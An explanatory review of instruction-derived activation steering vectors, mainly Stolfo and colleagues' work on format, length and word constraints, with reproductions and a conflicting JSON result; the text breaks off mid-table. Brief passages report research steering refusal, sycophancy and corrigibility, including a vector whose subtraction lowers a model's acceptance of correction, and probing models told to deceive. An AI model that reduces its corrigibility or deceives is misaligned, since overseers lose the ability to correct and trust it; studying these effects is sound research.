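# Steering vectors derived from instructions: output format, length and word constraints

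## What is an instruction-derived steering vector, and what would it show?

An instruction-derived steering vector is a list of numbers that represents how a language model's internal state changes when the prompt contains a particular instruction. Researchers obtain it by running the model on the same request with and without the instruction, then subtracting the second internal state from the first. They can then add the vector to the model's internal state while it answers a different request without the instruction, and see whether the answer follows the instruction anyway.

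The central study is *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* by Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. One of its prompts is "List some facts about Lionel Messi", and the paired prompt adds "ensuring the output is valid JSON". JSON is a text format that programs use to exchange data as labelled fields inside braces. Both prompts are about Messi, so most of what the model computes about him should cancel in the subtraction, and what remains should have something to do with JSON. A single pair still leaves a lot of noise, so Stolfo and colleagues average the difference over many requests on unrelated subjects that all carry the same instruction.

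### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It predicts the token that follows the prompt, adds it to the text and repeats this until the answer is complete. Almost all current language models are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of layers. The 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, for example, has 32 layers.

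For every token, the model holds a vector, a list of numbers whose length is fixed for each model (1,600 in GPT-2 XL, an older model used in early steering work). Before the first layer, this vector represents little more than the token itself. Each layer then adds to it. One part of the layer, called attention, brings in information from earlier tokens, and another part transforms each token's vector separately. The sum of the token's starting vector and everything the layers so far have added is called the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, describe it as a shared channel through which the parts of the model exchange information. The model uses the vector after the last layer to predict the next token.

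Activations are the numbers that a model computes as it runs, as opposed to its weights, which are fixed by training. Activation steering means changing the activations during a run to change the output, usually by adding a vector to the residual stream at some layer. Later layers process the altered total as they would any other, because every layer already adds to the stream. In a toy model with three numbers per token, the last token of the prompt might have the vector (2, 0, 1) without the JSON instruction and (2, 3, 1) with it. The difference is (0, 3, 0), and adding a positive multiple of it to another prompt's vector raises only the middle number. In real models, the difference is spread over thousands of numbers.

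### Constraints that a program can check

Stolfo and colleagues use "instruction" to mean a self-contained demand on one aspect of the output that a user could attach to many different requests, rather than any request at all. Here, such a demand is called a "constraint", and the request without it is the "base query". An output can satisfy a constraint without being factually correct. For example, a list of false facts about Messi satisfies a JSON constraint if the JSON is valid. Their experiments cover constraints on format, length and particular words.

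| Constraint | Example | What the program checks | What varies between prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Give the answer in JSON; use only lowercase letters | Whether the text has the required form | Often nothing, sometimes a number or a phrase |
| Length | Use at most three sentences | The count of sentences or words | The limit |
| Word | Do not use the word "AI" | Whether the word occurs | The word |

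Stolfo and colleagues also classify a request for a particular language, such as German or Urdu, as a format instruction, reasoning that it changes the surface of the answer but not its content.

Most of the test material comes from IFEval, a benchmark built at Google and described in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023). It covers 25 types of instruction that a simple program can verify, because human judges are slow and expensive, language models make mistakes as judges, and some instructions have no clear standard. People will disagree, for example, about whether a text has a funny tone. The benchmark has 541 prompts, each containing one or more of these instructions. Zhou and colleagues attached up to three randomly chosen instructions to a base request, used a language model to remove illogical combinations and vary the wording,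 and then checked and edited every prompt by hand.

For each constraint, the checker receives the constraint's type and settings, together with the response, and returns true or false. It does not interpret the prompt. *AM-Thinking-v1* (2025), a report on a model whose developers used the IFEval checker in training, shows a typical input. The user asks for tips for managing stress during a pandemic, in at least three bullet points and fewer than 100 words. The checker gets the label for bullet lists with the number 3, and the label for word counts with the number 100 and the relation "less than".

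A simple program can reject a response that follows the instruction. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an email that must end with "P.S. I do like the cake". A model may put that sentence in bold, and the asterisks that mark bold type then make an exact comparison fail. IFEval therefore has a loose score as well as a strict one. For the loose score, the program also checks versions of the response without the asterisks, without the first line (often "Sure, here it is") and without the last line, in every combination, and accepts the response if any version passes. This occasionally accepts a response that broke the instruction, such as an overlong answer that fits its word limit only without its first line. The two scores differed little for GPT-4 in 2023, which followed 83.6 percent of the instructions by the strict score and 85.4 percent by the loose one. Stolfo and colleagues use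 the loose score for format.

A more serious limitation is that the checker doesn't measure the quality of the response. A model can meet the "no commas" constraint by accident, or because it has broken down and is repeating one word. Any success rate for steering needs to be reported alongside the rate for the same model without steering and a separate measure of quality.

### Earlier steering work

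Researchers were already adding vectors to models' activations before 2024. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) introduced activation addition, which needs only one pair of prompts. They subtracted the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love" and added the difference to a model's activations while it continued the words "I hate you because". The model produced an insult without steering, but with the vector added it wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". When they added a vector for weddings at the best layer of GPT-2 XL, more than 90 percent of continuations contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2 percent without it.

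Topic and sentiment were the natural targets for such a simple method, but its results on some of them were weaker than they first seemed. The early version of *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* reported the best results to date on reducing toxic language and turning negative text positive, but the revised version (2025) withdraws that claim. On one standard set of prompts, the vector reduced toxicity by 20 percent, compared with 29 percent for the best competing method, and it made the text less fluent.

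Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, used a large set of pairs instead of a single one. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) treats this as the main difference between the two methods. The two prompts in each pair contained the same multiple-choice question but ended in different answer letters, one for the behaviour and one for its opposite. Averaging over hundreds of pairs removes much of what is specific to any one question. The targets were seven behaviours that interest safety researchers, including refusal, hallucination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, adding the vector for corrigibility, roughly a willingness to accept correction, raised the average probability of the matching answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the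 probability to 0.45. But adding the sycophancy vector in the same test lowered the probability from 0.63 to 0.60, when it should have raised it.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for where a model represents a task that it has picked up from examples. If a prompt lists several words with their opposites and ends with a new word, for instance, a model will usually supply its opposite without being told the task. They found a small number of attention heads (the units that move information between tokens) whose summed output could make the model perform the same task when added to its activations on a prompt with no examples. In the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, this raised average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5 to 57.5 percent, counting only questions that the model could answer when given examples. The way the vector is built evidently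 matters a good deal, since a simpler vector, the average of the activations at the end of the example prompts, reached only 9.5 percent.

Exact constraints are harder to steer toward than qualities such as tone or topic. Making a text somewhat more cheerful or somewhat more about weddings is a partial success, but JSON with a missing brace is invalid. Constraints also come in endless variants, since any number can be a limit and any word can be forbidden. When Stolfo and colleagues began, it was unclear whether models represent such constraints as directions in activation space, or whether adding those directions would reliably produce the required form.

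They tested four small models with openly available weights: Mistral 7B v0.1, from 2023, and Phi-3 Mini and the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, all from 2024. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, repeated the format experiments on the same four models and added Llama and Qwen models of similar size, also from 2024, for other tests. Steering requires reading and altering a model's activations, which the usual commercial interfaces do not allow, so in practice it requires open weights. These experiments do not show how far the findings hold for the much larger systems of 2026.

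### Three separate questions

Stolfo and colleagues compare each model with and without steering, both on prompts that include the written constraint and on prompts that omit it.

Comparing outputs on the base query alone, with and without the vector, tests whether the vector is sufficient to produce the behaviour. The prompt doesn't mention JSON, so if JSON appears much more often with the vector, the vector is sufficient to that extent.

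When the prompt already states the constraint, the vector can still help, since models do not always follow instructions and tend to drift from them as the response grows longer. An improvement here may be the more useful result in practice, but it is weaker evidence of what the vector contains, because the prompt also supplies the instruction.

It also matters whether the vector encodes an instruction's details, such as a number or phrase. "Answer in at most three sentences" contains a number that can vary, while "Answer in JSON" has no such detail. IFEval includes a constraint that the response must end with an exact phrase, which differs from prompt to prompt. Averaging over these prompts will tend to keep the shared requirement to end with a set phrase and lose the phrase itself. Heyman and Vandeputte count five instruction types in the format test that need a number or phrase. A vector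 could therefore work well for JSON, or shorten every answer, without encoding the limit of three sentences.

### Why steering is causal evidence

Researchers can also study what a model represents without changing anything. They usually train a probe, a small separate model that predicts some property from the activations. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict the length of a response from the activations for the prompt, before the model had produced any tokens. The predictions correlated strongly with the true lengths in models trained to follow instructions, and Dong and colleagues conclude that the models plan their responses.

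A probe alone can't support that conclusion. A request for an essay usually gets a longer answer than a request for a date, so a probe might predict length from the kind of request, even if the model doesn't use a representation of length when it writes. Barez and colleagues add that activations can contain leftover information from earlier processing, which no later layer uses.

Experiments can measure the gap between what a probe can decode and what drives the output. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truthfulness in Gemma 2 9B while the model judged statements true or false under instructions to deceive. They split the activations into features and deleted 16 at a time. Deleting features that mattered both to the probe and to the model's answer changed 13 percent of the answers. Deleting features that ranked high only for the probe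 changed 6 percent, and deleting random ones changed 1 percent. Conversely, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in image models that count objects, swapping some activations altered the count even though probes recovered little information about the count from them.

Steering the base query is an intervention of this second sort. The request and the weights stay the same, and the model always picks its most probable next token, so chance plays no part in the comparison. If compliance rises, the added vector caused the rise. Barez and colleagues accept such results as evidence of causal influence but warn against inferring a mechanism from them, because a vector may act on several features at once or produce the behaviour by a route that the model does not normally take. So even if adding a vector yields JSON, the model may not rely on that vector when it reads a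 written request for JSON. Failure is even harder to interpret, because the model may represent the constraint well but in a form that one vector at one layer cannot supply.

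## How is the vector computed, and how is it added to the model?

To compute a vector for one constraint, Stolfo and colleagues needed many pairs of prompts that differ only in that constraint. IFEval does not contain such pairs, and its data does not mark which words of a prompt express which constraint, so they had GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model from 2024, split the prompts into parts and recombine them.

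### Building the pairs

GPT-4o first received an IFEval prompt with a list of its constraints and had to return the request without them. It also received one worked example, which asks for a travel itinerary for Japan in a Shakespearean style and without commas. The simplified version drops only the rule about commas. IFEval has no check for style, so the Shakespearean style counts as part of the base query.

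GPT-4o then incorporated each format constraint into each base query, again with an example to imitate. The researchers discarded any combination that also appears in the test prompts, which left about 450 examples for each format constraint. The wording varies between examples, and the numbers can too. For instance, one prompt may specify three bullet points and another six.

Automatic rewriting also introduces errors. In one published example, the base query is a request for a summary of the Wikipedia page on Raymond III, Count of Tripoli. The version with a bullet-point constraint requires exactly three bullet points, but it also requires more than 300 words, a leftover from the original IFEval prompt. The two prompts therefore differ in required length as well as in bullet points. Averaging dilutes such errors as long as they are rare.

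The study also covers 19 languages, but Heyman and Vandeputte reran the original code and counted only 14 with examples for both training and testing.

Length and word constraints needed less data. For length, Stolfo and colleagues took 50 base queries and appended phrases they had written, such as "Be concise". For each word, they took 20 base queries, often unrelated to the word, and appended phrases such as "The output should contain the word", followed by the word. Twenty examples were enough to produce working vectors, but they did not study in detail how the number of examples affects the result.

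Stolfo and colleagues also kept every pair, whether or not the model would have obeyed the instruction. If a model ignores an instruction, its activations may contain little information about it, and including them would weaken the average. They suggest filtering out such cases in future work. Heyman and Vandeputte trained their own steering methods on this data and kept only examples whose response passed the checker. But they also changed other parts of the method, so their results do not isolate the benefit of filtering.

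### Reading the activations at the last token

The researchers run the model on both prompts of a pair and record the residual stream at the last token of the input. Only the last token can draw on the whole prompt, because attention brings in information only from earlier tokens. In a model with chat training, the last token is usually the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Both prompts then end in the same token, however the user's request ends, so subtracting one recording from the other removes that token's own contribution. For models without chat training, the researchers write each prompt as a question followed by "A:", which has the same effect.

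In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) compared this choice with several alternatives in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They kept the steering method fixed and changed only the text and token positions from which they read the activations. They tried to make the models mention a topic such as coffee, adopt a mood or style, refuse a request, or give nonsensical answers. A separate language model judged whether each response showed the intended behaviour and was still readable.

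Ye and colleagues got the highest average success rate, 47.6 percent, by reading the last token of a prompt that contained the instruction but no answer. Averaging over all the tokens of the same prompt gave 33.3 percent. Using only an answer that already showed the behaviour gave about 20 percent with either method. They conclude that the useful signal lies more in the model's state just before it produces the behaviour than in its representation of text that already contains it.

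They also got cleaner vectors by subtracting the activation for the same closing text without the material that set up the behaviour. Stolfo and colleagues used pairs with much the same design.

This is decent support for using the last token, with some reservations. In one of the three models, Qwen 2.5 7B, averaging over a prompt and its answer did slightly better, at 52.7 percent against 50.6 percent. Ye and colleagues also report each source's best result over many layers and strengths, so the rates are those reached after a search. None of their targets is a constraint that a program could check exactly, although answering with many emoji comes close.

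### From differences to a direction

Suppose there are N pairs. Let xᵢ⁺ be the activation for the i-th prompt with the instruction and xᵢ the activation for the same request without it, both at the last token and at the same layer. The average difference is

v = (1/N) Σ (xᵢ⁺ − xᵢ)

and dividing v by its own length gives a vector of length one that points the same way:

u = v / ‖v‖

Suppose a toy model has two numbers per token, and one pair gives the difference (2, 5) while another gives (4, 3). Their average is v = (3, 4), which points in a direction between the two differences. The length of v is √(3² + 4²) = 5, and dividing v by its length gives u = (0.6, 0.8). Each layer has its own u.

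### The weight for format constraints

Since u always has length one, a separate number has to determine how strongly to steer. This is the steering weight c, and the model continues its run with x + cu in place of the original activation x. In earlier methods, such as the activation addition of Turner and colleagues, the researcher chooses one weight and uses it at every token that the method steers. For format constraints, Stolfo and colleagues calculate the weight separately for each token:

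c = z̄ − x·u

Here x·u is the projection of the token's activation, meaning how far it already extends in the direction u. The target z̄ is the average projection for the prompts that contained the instruction:

z̄ = (1/N) Σ xᵢ⁺·u

With u = (0.6, 0.8) again and z̄ = 10, a token with the activation (4, 2) has a projection of 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 4. This is 6 below the target, so c = 6 and the model adds 6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.6, 4.8). The new activation is (7.6, 6.8), and its projection is 10. A token with the activation (4, 12) has a projection of 12, which is 2 above the target, so c = −2 and the model adds (−1.2, −1.6), which lowers the projection to 10.

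Steering sets every token's projection on u to the same value, z̄, and leaves the part of the activation at right angles to u unchanged. Because u has length one, adding cu raises the projection by exactly c, so x·u + c = z̄ whatever x was. In the example, the direction (0.8, −0.6) is at right angles to u, and the first token's projection on it is 2 both before and after steering.

If the formula were applied to the last tokens of the base queries, where the data was collected, the average weight would be the average projection with the instruction minus the average projection without it. This difference is v·u, which equals the length of v. On average, the model would therefore receive the same change that the written instruction produced. The change would be larger for prompts that start further from the target.

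A fixed weight adds the same amount whatever the projection already is. With a weight of 6, the token with a projection of 12 would end at 18, far beyond the usual value for a prompt with the instruction. Stolfo and colleagues chose their formula to avoid correcting too little or too much.

Its weakness is that z̄ comes from the last token of the prompt but is applied at every token, including commas and the middles of words. These tokens would not necessarily have the same projection if the user had written the instruction. Heyman and Vandeputte find that a real prompt changes some tokens strongly and others hardly at all, and this may be one reason why steering has less effect than prompting. The target also stays the same throughout the response, and Stolfo and colleagues suggest that varying the strength might improve the results.

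They steer at every token because models tend to drift from an instruction as they write. Steering the tokens of the user's request as well as the response may matter less. Heyman and Vandeputte found no substantial difference between steering both and steering only the response when they tested personality traits such as sycophancy.

### Choosing a layer

The researchers add the vector at only one layer, which they choose by experiment. For format constraints, they set aside 96 of the synthetic prompts for validation, eight for each of 12 constraints (not counting languages). They steer the model at a range of layers and count how many of its responses pass the checker.

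That count alone would favour some layers where steering ruins the text, since a broken response can still satisfy a constraint, so the researchers also compute the perplexity of each response under GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019. Perplexity measures how hard a text is to predict. A value of 2.5 means that GPT-2's predictions were, on average, about as uncertain as a choice among two or three equally likely tokens. A very low value can indicate broken text, which is often repetitive and therefore easy to predict. The researchers reject a layer if even one response at that layer has a perplexity below 2.5, or below 4 for word constraints. Models without chat training sometimes produce low-perplexity text even without steering, so for them the researchers reject a layer only if steering makes such text more frequent.

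Among the remaining layers, they take the one with the highest accuracy, or the earliest if several tie. If no layer improves on the unsteered model, they do not steer for that constraint. The table lists the choices for prompts without the written instruction.

| Constraint | Phi-3 Mini (32 layers) | Gemma 2 2B (26) | Mistral 7B (32) | Gemma 2 9B (42) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No commas | 10 | 11 | 14 | 22 |
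| All lowercase | 18 | 17 | 18 | 22 |
| All capitals | 28 | 11 | 28 | 28 |
| Some words in capitals | 18 | 21 | 12 | 16 |
| Bullet points | 20 | 5 | 24 | 16 |
| Highlighted text | 26 | 5 | 24 | 12 |
| Quotation marks around the response | 26 | 11 | none | 34 |
| Title | none | none | none | 34 |
| JSON | none | none | 16 | none |
| Several sections | none | none | none | none |
| Set phrase at the end | none | none | none | none |
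| One of three set answers | none | none | none | none |

In 19 of the 48 cases, no layer helped. Stolfo and colleagues report that the vectors for titles and set answers sometimes pushed the model too hard toward tokens associated with the instruction. For example, titles must be enclosed in double angle brackets, and the steered model would repeat the character "<". For sections, the perplexity filter excluded a layer of Phi-3 at which many responses had become abnormally predictable.

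The best layer also depends on whether the prompt states the constraint. For lowercase text in Phi-3, it changes from layer 18 to layer 30 when the prompt includes the instruction. For JSON with the instruction included, the search finds a useful layer in Phi-3 and both Gemma models but no longer in Mistral.

Eight prompts per constraint are very few for a search over many layers. Each additional response that passes the checker raises the score by 12.5 percentage points, so a single lucky response can determine which layer the researchers choose, or whether they steer at all. Heyman and Vandeputte say they used the layers that worked best for the original method, but some of them differ considerably from those Stolfo and colleagues list. In Phi-3, Heyman and Vandeputte use layer 21 instead of 10 for the ban on commas, and layer 7 instead of 18 for words in capitals. For JSON, they use the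 middle layer in all four models.

The search may also have missed some layers that work. To save time, the researchers stopped each validation response after 384 tokens, while the final test allowed 2,048. A long JSON answer that stops early lacks its closing brace and fails the check, and a response that should end with a set phrase is cut off before reaching it. Stopping early would also hide a breakdown later in the text.

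The perplexity filter catches repetition, but Stolfo and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss factual and logical errors. The IFEval checker can't catch these errors either. For example, its test for sections only looks for section headings, so it accepts empty sections.

### Weights for length and words

One target for the projection is reasonable for JSON, because a response either is valid JSON or isn't. With length, users may want different degrees of shortening, from a slightly shorter answer to a single sentence, so Stolfo and colleagues set the weight c by hand and try several values, such as 5, 10, 20 and 40. They add the vector at layer 12 in Phi-3 and layer 16 in Gemma 2 9B. A fixed weight shifts every token's projection by the same amount, so at c = 20, projections of 4 and 12 become 24 and 32.

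For word constraints, the researchers started from the formula, but it sometimes gave a weight too low to affect the output, particularly in Gemma 2 2B. They suspect that the average includes too many prompts on which the model did not follow the instruction. The strength of the signal also depends on how well the word fits the request. "Goal" is easy to include in an answer about Messi, while "chromosome" is much harder, and the 20 base queries for a word are often unrelated to it.

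They therefore used the formula only as a guide. In Phi-3, it gave an average weight of about 42 at layer 26 and 52 at layer 28, and the researchers tried 40, 60, 80 and 100 at layers 24, 26 and 28. In Gemma 2 2B, the averages were about 55 at layer 22 and 74 at layer 24, and they tried 60, 80, 100 and 120 at both layers. To judge the combinations of weight and layer in this grid search, they had GPT-4o write 276 pairs, each consisting of a question and words likely to appear in its answer. They also applied the perplexity filter here.

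To make a model avoid a word, the vector for including that word is subtracted, because vectors computed from prompts that forbid a word often make it more likely.

Weights at different layers are not directly comparable. Because u has length one, c is the length of the added vector, but the same length can be a larger change at one layer than at another. For example, a weight of 20 at layer 12 isn't necessarily a weaker intervention than a weight of 60 at layer 24. Heyman and Vandeputte found that a prompt for a personality trait changed the activations by a larger absolute amount in the later layers.

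### Inspecting the vectors before use

Before steering with the format vectors, Stolfo and colleagues looked for signs that they had captured the instructions. The most readable test is vocabulary projection. A model normally multiplies the activation after its last layer by an output matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The researchers multiplied the instruction vectors by the same matrix and listed the tokens with the highest scores. These are some of the results for Phi-3:

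| Constraint | Layer of the vector | Tokens with the highest scores |
|---|---|---|
| JSON | 18 | "[{", "json", "JSON" |
| All capitals | 28 | "PRO", "TH", "FOR", "AND" |
| All lowercase | 18 | "lower", "lowest", "russ" |
| German | 16 | "die", "im", "dies" |
| Urdu | 24 | "Islam", "Pakistan", "Pak" |

The vectors promote tokens related to their instructions, but the relation varies. The German vector promotes common German words, and the vector for capitals promotes pieces of words in capitals, so both sets of tokens look like the start of a suitable answer. The Urdu vector promotes words about Pakistan and Islam in the Latin alphabet, which an Urdu answer would not normally contain. Similarly, the lowercase vector promotes the word "lower". These tokens reflect the subject of the instruction more than the text the model has to write to follow it.

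Suitable tokens do not guarantee that steering will work. The JSON vector has one of the most convincing token lists, yet the search found no layer of Phi-3 at which it helped without the written instruction. JSON needs brackets, labels and commas in the right places throughout, and making braces more likely is only a small part of that.

Conversely, a vector can work well even if the tokens it promotes make no sense. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) studied vectors for 12 simple tasks, such as giving the opposite of a word, in six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each vector was the average difference between activations for prompts with worked examples of the task and prompts without them. Some vectors made the model answer correctly more than 90 percent of the time and still promoted an incoherent set of tokens. Steering worked best at layers 2 to 8, whereas the model's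 output matrix could decode the answer from the activations only around layers 28 to 32. The layers in between evidently change what the vector adds substantially, and vocabulary projection skips them. These vectors came from examples, not written instructions, so instruction vectors may behave differently, but a meaningless list of tokens would still be a poor reason to discard one.

Stolfo and colleagues also compared whole activations by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Across the layers of Phi-3, they compared last-token activations for three kinds of prompt pair: the same request with and without the instruction, different requests with the same instruction, and different requests with no instruction. For the instruction to answer in Urdu, activations were more similar between prompts that shared only the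 instruction than between prompts that shared only the request. For the quotation-mark instruction, activations were clearly more similar between prompts that shared the instruction than between prompts with nothing in common, which the researchers take as a sign that the model captures the instruction at least partially.

This shows that the instruction leaves a trace at the last token, which the method requires, but not that the model uses the trace to produce the format. Any shared sentence might make two prompts more alike, even one that contains no instruction, and the comparison doesn't control for this.

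Similarity between steering vectors is also a poor predictor of their effects. Nadaf extracted vectors for the same task from differently worded prompts and tested whether a vector from one wording worked on another. After accounting for the task, the cosine similarity of the two vectors explained at most about one additional percent of the variation in success.

Stolfo and colleagues used t-SNE to plot the differences for individual pairs, before averaging, at layer 20 of Phi-3. This method arranges points with many dimensions on a flat page and is designed to keep close neighbours together. The differences for the ban on commas, lowercase text, JSON, titles and quotation marks formed separate clusters. Those for all capitals and for some words in capitals lay close together. The differences for set answers were scattered, as were those for set final phrases, which vary from prompt to prompt.

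But t-SNE plots can make clusters look much more distinct than they are. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, prove that any plot with well-separated clusters could equally have come from data whose clusters are barely separated. This is because t-SNE gives the same result when the same amount is added to every squared distance between points. A large enough addition makes all the points almost equally far apart, but keeps the order of the distances, and so each point's nearest neighbours, the same. The plot for Phi-3 is therefore reasonable evidence that pairs with the same instruction tend to be neighbours, but it shows little about how far apart the instructions are.

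Scattered points are also weak evidence. Bergam and colleagues show that adding a single point to data with two real clusters can make both clusters disappear from the plot.

The clusters also don't predict which vectors will be useful. JSON and titles are among the clearest groups in the plot, but the search found no layer at which steering for either one helped Phi-3 without the written instruction.

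## Can a vector replace a written format instruction?

On average, a vector cannot replace a written format instruction. When Stolfo and colleagues added format vectors to requests that carried no instruction, the share of responses in the required format rose from about 10 percent to about 30 percent. With the written instruction and no vector, it was between 60 and 90 percent. The results vary widely by format. In some models, the vector for lowercase text works better than the written instruction, but the vectors for several other formats don't help.

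### The main experiment

The test set consists of 163 IFEval prompts that concern format. They cover the 12 format constraints and requests for particular languages, an average of 12 or 13 prompts per type if all the languages count as one. Stolfo and colleagues removed the constraint from each prompt and gave the model the remaining base query twice, once with the vector for that constraint and once without it. The IFEval program then checked both responses against the removed constraint.

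Without steering, about 10 percent of responses passed by accident. To check whether the rise to 30 percent with steering could also be an accident, the researchers used McNemar's test, which suits experiments that try two conditions on the same prompts. The test counts only the prompts where one response passes and the other fails. If the vector made no difference, the steered response should be the one that passes in about half of them. For example, if 36 of the 163 prompts changed from failing to passing and 4 changed from passing to failing, the pass rate would rise by about 20 percentage points, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about once in five million experiments. The rise was significant in all four models, with this probability below the researchers' threshold of 1 in 100.

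The steered average of 30 percent includes constraints for which the layer search found nothing useful, so the model ran without steering on those. The average is a fair measure of the whole method, since a user could not rely on those vectors either, but it understates the effect of a vector that works.

### The 2026 reproduction

Heyman and Vandeputte reran the original code and compared its results with those from the written instruction. They report the percentage of responses that pass, averaged with equal weight for each instruction type.

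| Model | No instruction, no steering | Steering, original study | Steering, reproduction | Written instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 11.9 | 30.1 | 29.0 | 72.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.6 | 30.1 | 39.1 | 66.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 6.8 | 14.1 | 19.8 | 61.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11.4 | 28.9 | 30.8 | 85.7 |

"About 30 percent" therefore fairly describes three models, but Mistral reached only half that in the original study. With accidental passes subtracted, the vectors in the reproduction delivered 51 percent of the written instruction's improvement in Gemma 2 2B and 24 to 28 percent in the other three models.

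The reproduction agrees well with the original for Phi-3 and Gemma 2 9B. For Gemma 2 2B, its result is nine points higher, possibly because the two studies chose different layers or averaged differently. Both studies used the same test prompts and code, so their agreement shows that the calculation is repeatable, but it is weaker evidence of how well the vectors would work on new requests.

Models that follow written instructions better do not seem to be easier to steer. Gemma 2 9B follows the written instruction much more often than the smaller Gemma 2 model, yet its vectors did worse in the reproduction. Heyman and Vandeputte came much closer to matching prompting with interventions they trained to imitate it, so the limit is not inherent in activation steering.

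### Which formats a vector can produce

Letter case gave the best results. In both Phi-3 and Gemma 2 2B, Stolfo and colleagues got more compliant responses from the casing vectors alone than from the written instruction alone. One capital letter anywhere makes a response fail the lowercase check, and the vector acts at every token, which leaves the model fewer chances to make a mistake. The narrow check also raises the vectors' scores, because a repetitive answer in capitals still passes. The researchers found at least one such answer.

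The vector for highlighted text also brought a large improvement in Phi-3. Three constraints had no useful layer in any of the four models: a response in several labelled sections, a set phrase at the end, and a choice among three set answers. The end phrase fails because it differs from prompt to prompt, so averaging removes it.

The same explanation does not work for the set answers. Stolfo and colleagues describe this constraint as a choice between yes, no and maybe, and in their example the model has to reply "My answer is yes.", "My answer is no." or "My answer is maybe." Averaging would lose little here. The models are also able to give these answers, since they follow the written instruction almost perfectly. They follow written instructions for titles almost perfectly too, but only Gemma 2 9B had a useful layer for titles.

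Most of the successful constraints apply throughout the response, such as writing only in lowercase or using no commas. A vector suits these constraints because it pushes in the same direction at every token. A title has to appear once, in one place, and a constant push toward angle brackets can produce strings such as "<<<" instead. Section labels, closing phrases and set answers also require specific text at a specific point. Quotation marks around the whole response do not fit this account well, since they belong only at the two ends, yet the search found a useful layer for them in three models.

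A language instruction also applies to the whole response, and the results varied widely between models. Of 19 languages, the search found a useful layer for 17 in Gemma 2 9B, 13 in Phi-3, 9 in Gemma 2 2B and 7 in Mistral. German, Portuguese, Russian, Italian, Finnish and Bulgarian had one in all four models, while Gujarati and Punjabi had none in any. This is probably because the weaker models write some of these languages badly or not at all, and a vector cannot supply an ability that the model lacks. The average of 30 percent does not include all of these successes, because the languages that Stolfo and colleagues list for the IFEval prompts do not include Italian, Finnish or Bulgarian.

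### The conflict over JSON

Published results disagree most about JSON. Stolfo and colleagues found no layer at which the vector helped without the written instruction in Phi-3 or in either Gemma 2 model. But Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, reports that 97.56 percent of responses passed without the written instruction. Xie used the chat-trained Gemma 2 9B and, like Stolfo and colleagues, a vector that is the average difference in activations between prompts with and without the instruction.

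The two experiments differ in almost everything else:

| | Stolfo and colleagues | Xie |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | Searched for with eight validation prompts | Layer 31 of 42, chosen in advance |
| Strength | Moves each token's projection to a target | Adds twice the average difference |
| Text filter | Excludes a layer if any response is too predictable | None reported |
| Test prompts | JSON prompts among 163 from IFEval | A fifth of a pool of 409 |
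| Score | Loose | Not stated |

The difference in strength may matter most. At the last token of the prompt, Stolfo and colleagues' formula adds, on average, exactly the difference that the written instruction makes. Xie adds twice that amount, even when a token already has a high projection. The gap may be smaller in practice, because Xie describes shrinking the steered activation back to its original norm as a typical step, which would weaken the change.

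The layer is a less convincing explanation. Stolfo and colleagues chose only even-numbered layers for Gemma 2 9B, so they may well have tried layers 30 and 32 but not 31. It would be surprising if the vector worked almost perfectly at one layer and not at all at its neighbours. They also found that steering Gemma 2 2B for JSON at later layers lowered accuracy and made the text worse, although the prompt included the instruction in that case.

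Their search could also have rejected a layer that worked, because it cut long answers short and used a perplexity filter. JSON repeats many labels and punctuation marks, so the filter may reject a good response as too predictable.

Xie's pool of 409 prompts is too large to be IFEval's JSON prompts, because the whole benchmark has only 541 prompts. It must be an enlarged set, probably much like the synthetic prompts that Stolfo and colleagues used to compute their vectors. A fifth of 409 is about 82, and 80 passes out of 82 would give the score of 97.56 percent. Eighty-two is more JSON prompts than the original test can have contained, so luck is not a plausible explanation for the high score.

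It is less clear how Xie scored the responses. Xie mentions that all the steered responses began with "fastjson", the name of a Java library for handling JSON. Text that starts with this word is not valid JSON, so a strict check should reject every one of these responses. A loose check would accept them if "fastjson" stood alone on the first line, because it also tests the response without that line. Xie may instead have removed the word before scoring, or used a more lenient checker.

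Both results can therefore be correct. The negative result covers only one recipe and a small search, so it does not show that Gemma 2 9B lacks a direction for JSON. Xie's result is good evidence that stronger steering can make this model produce JSON, or something very close to it, almost every time. But we can't compare its 97.56 percent with the other pass rates without knowing how it was scored. We also don't know whether the responses answered the request, since an empty pair of braces is valid JSON. Running Xie's vector on the original test prompts with the strict checker, at one and two times the average difference, would resolve most of these questions.

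### Casing, and steering with single features

Xie also tested casing in Gemma 2 9B and compared the difference vector with directions from a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions, called features, which it selects from a dictionary of many thousands. Many features respond to a recognisable kind of text, and a language model can write a short label for each one. A clearly labelled feature might therefore show what a steering intervention does, which a difference vector does not.

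To find candidates, Xie recorded which five features were most active at the last token, with and without the instruction, and kept those that appeared only with it. Each steering run then used one feature. These are the percentages of responses that passed:

| Condition | All lowercase | All capitals |
|---|---|---|
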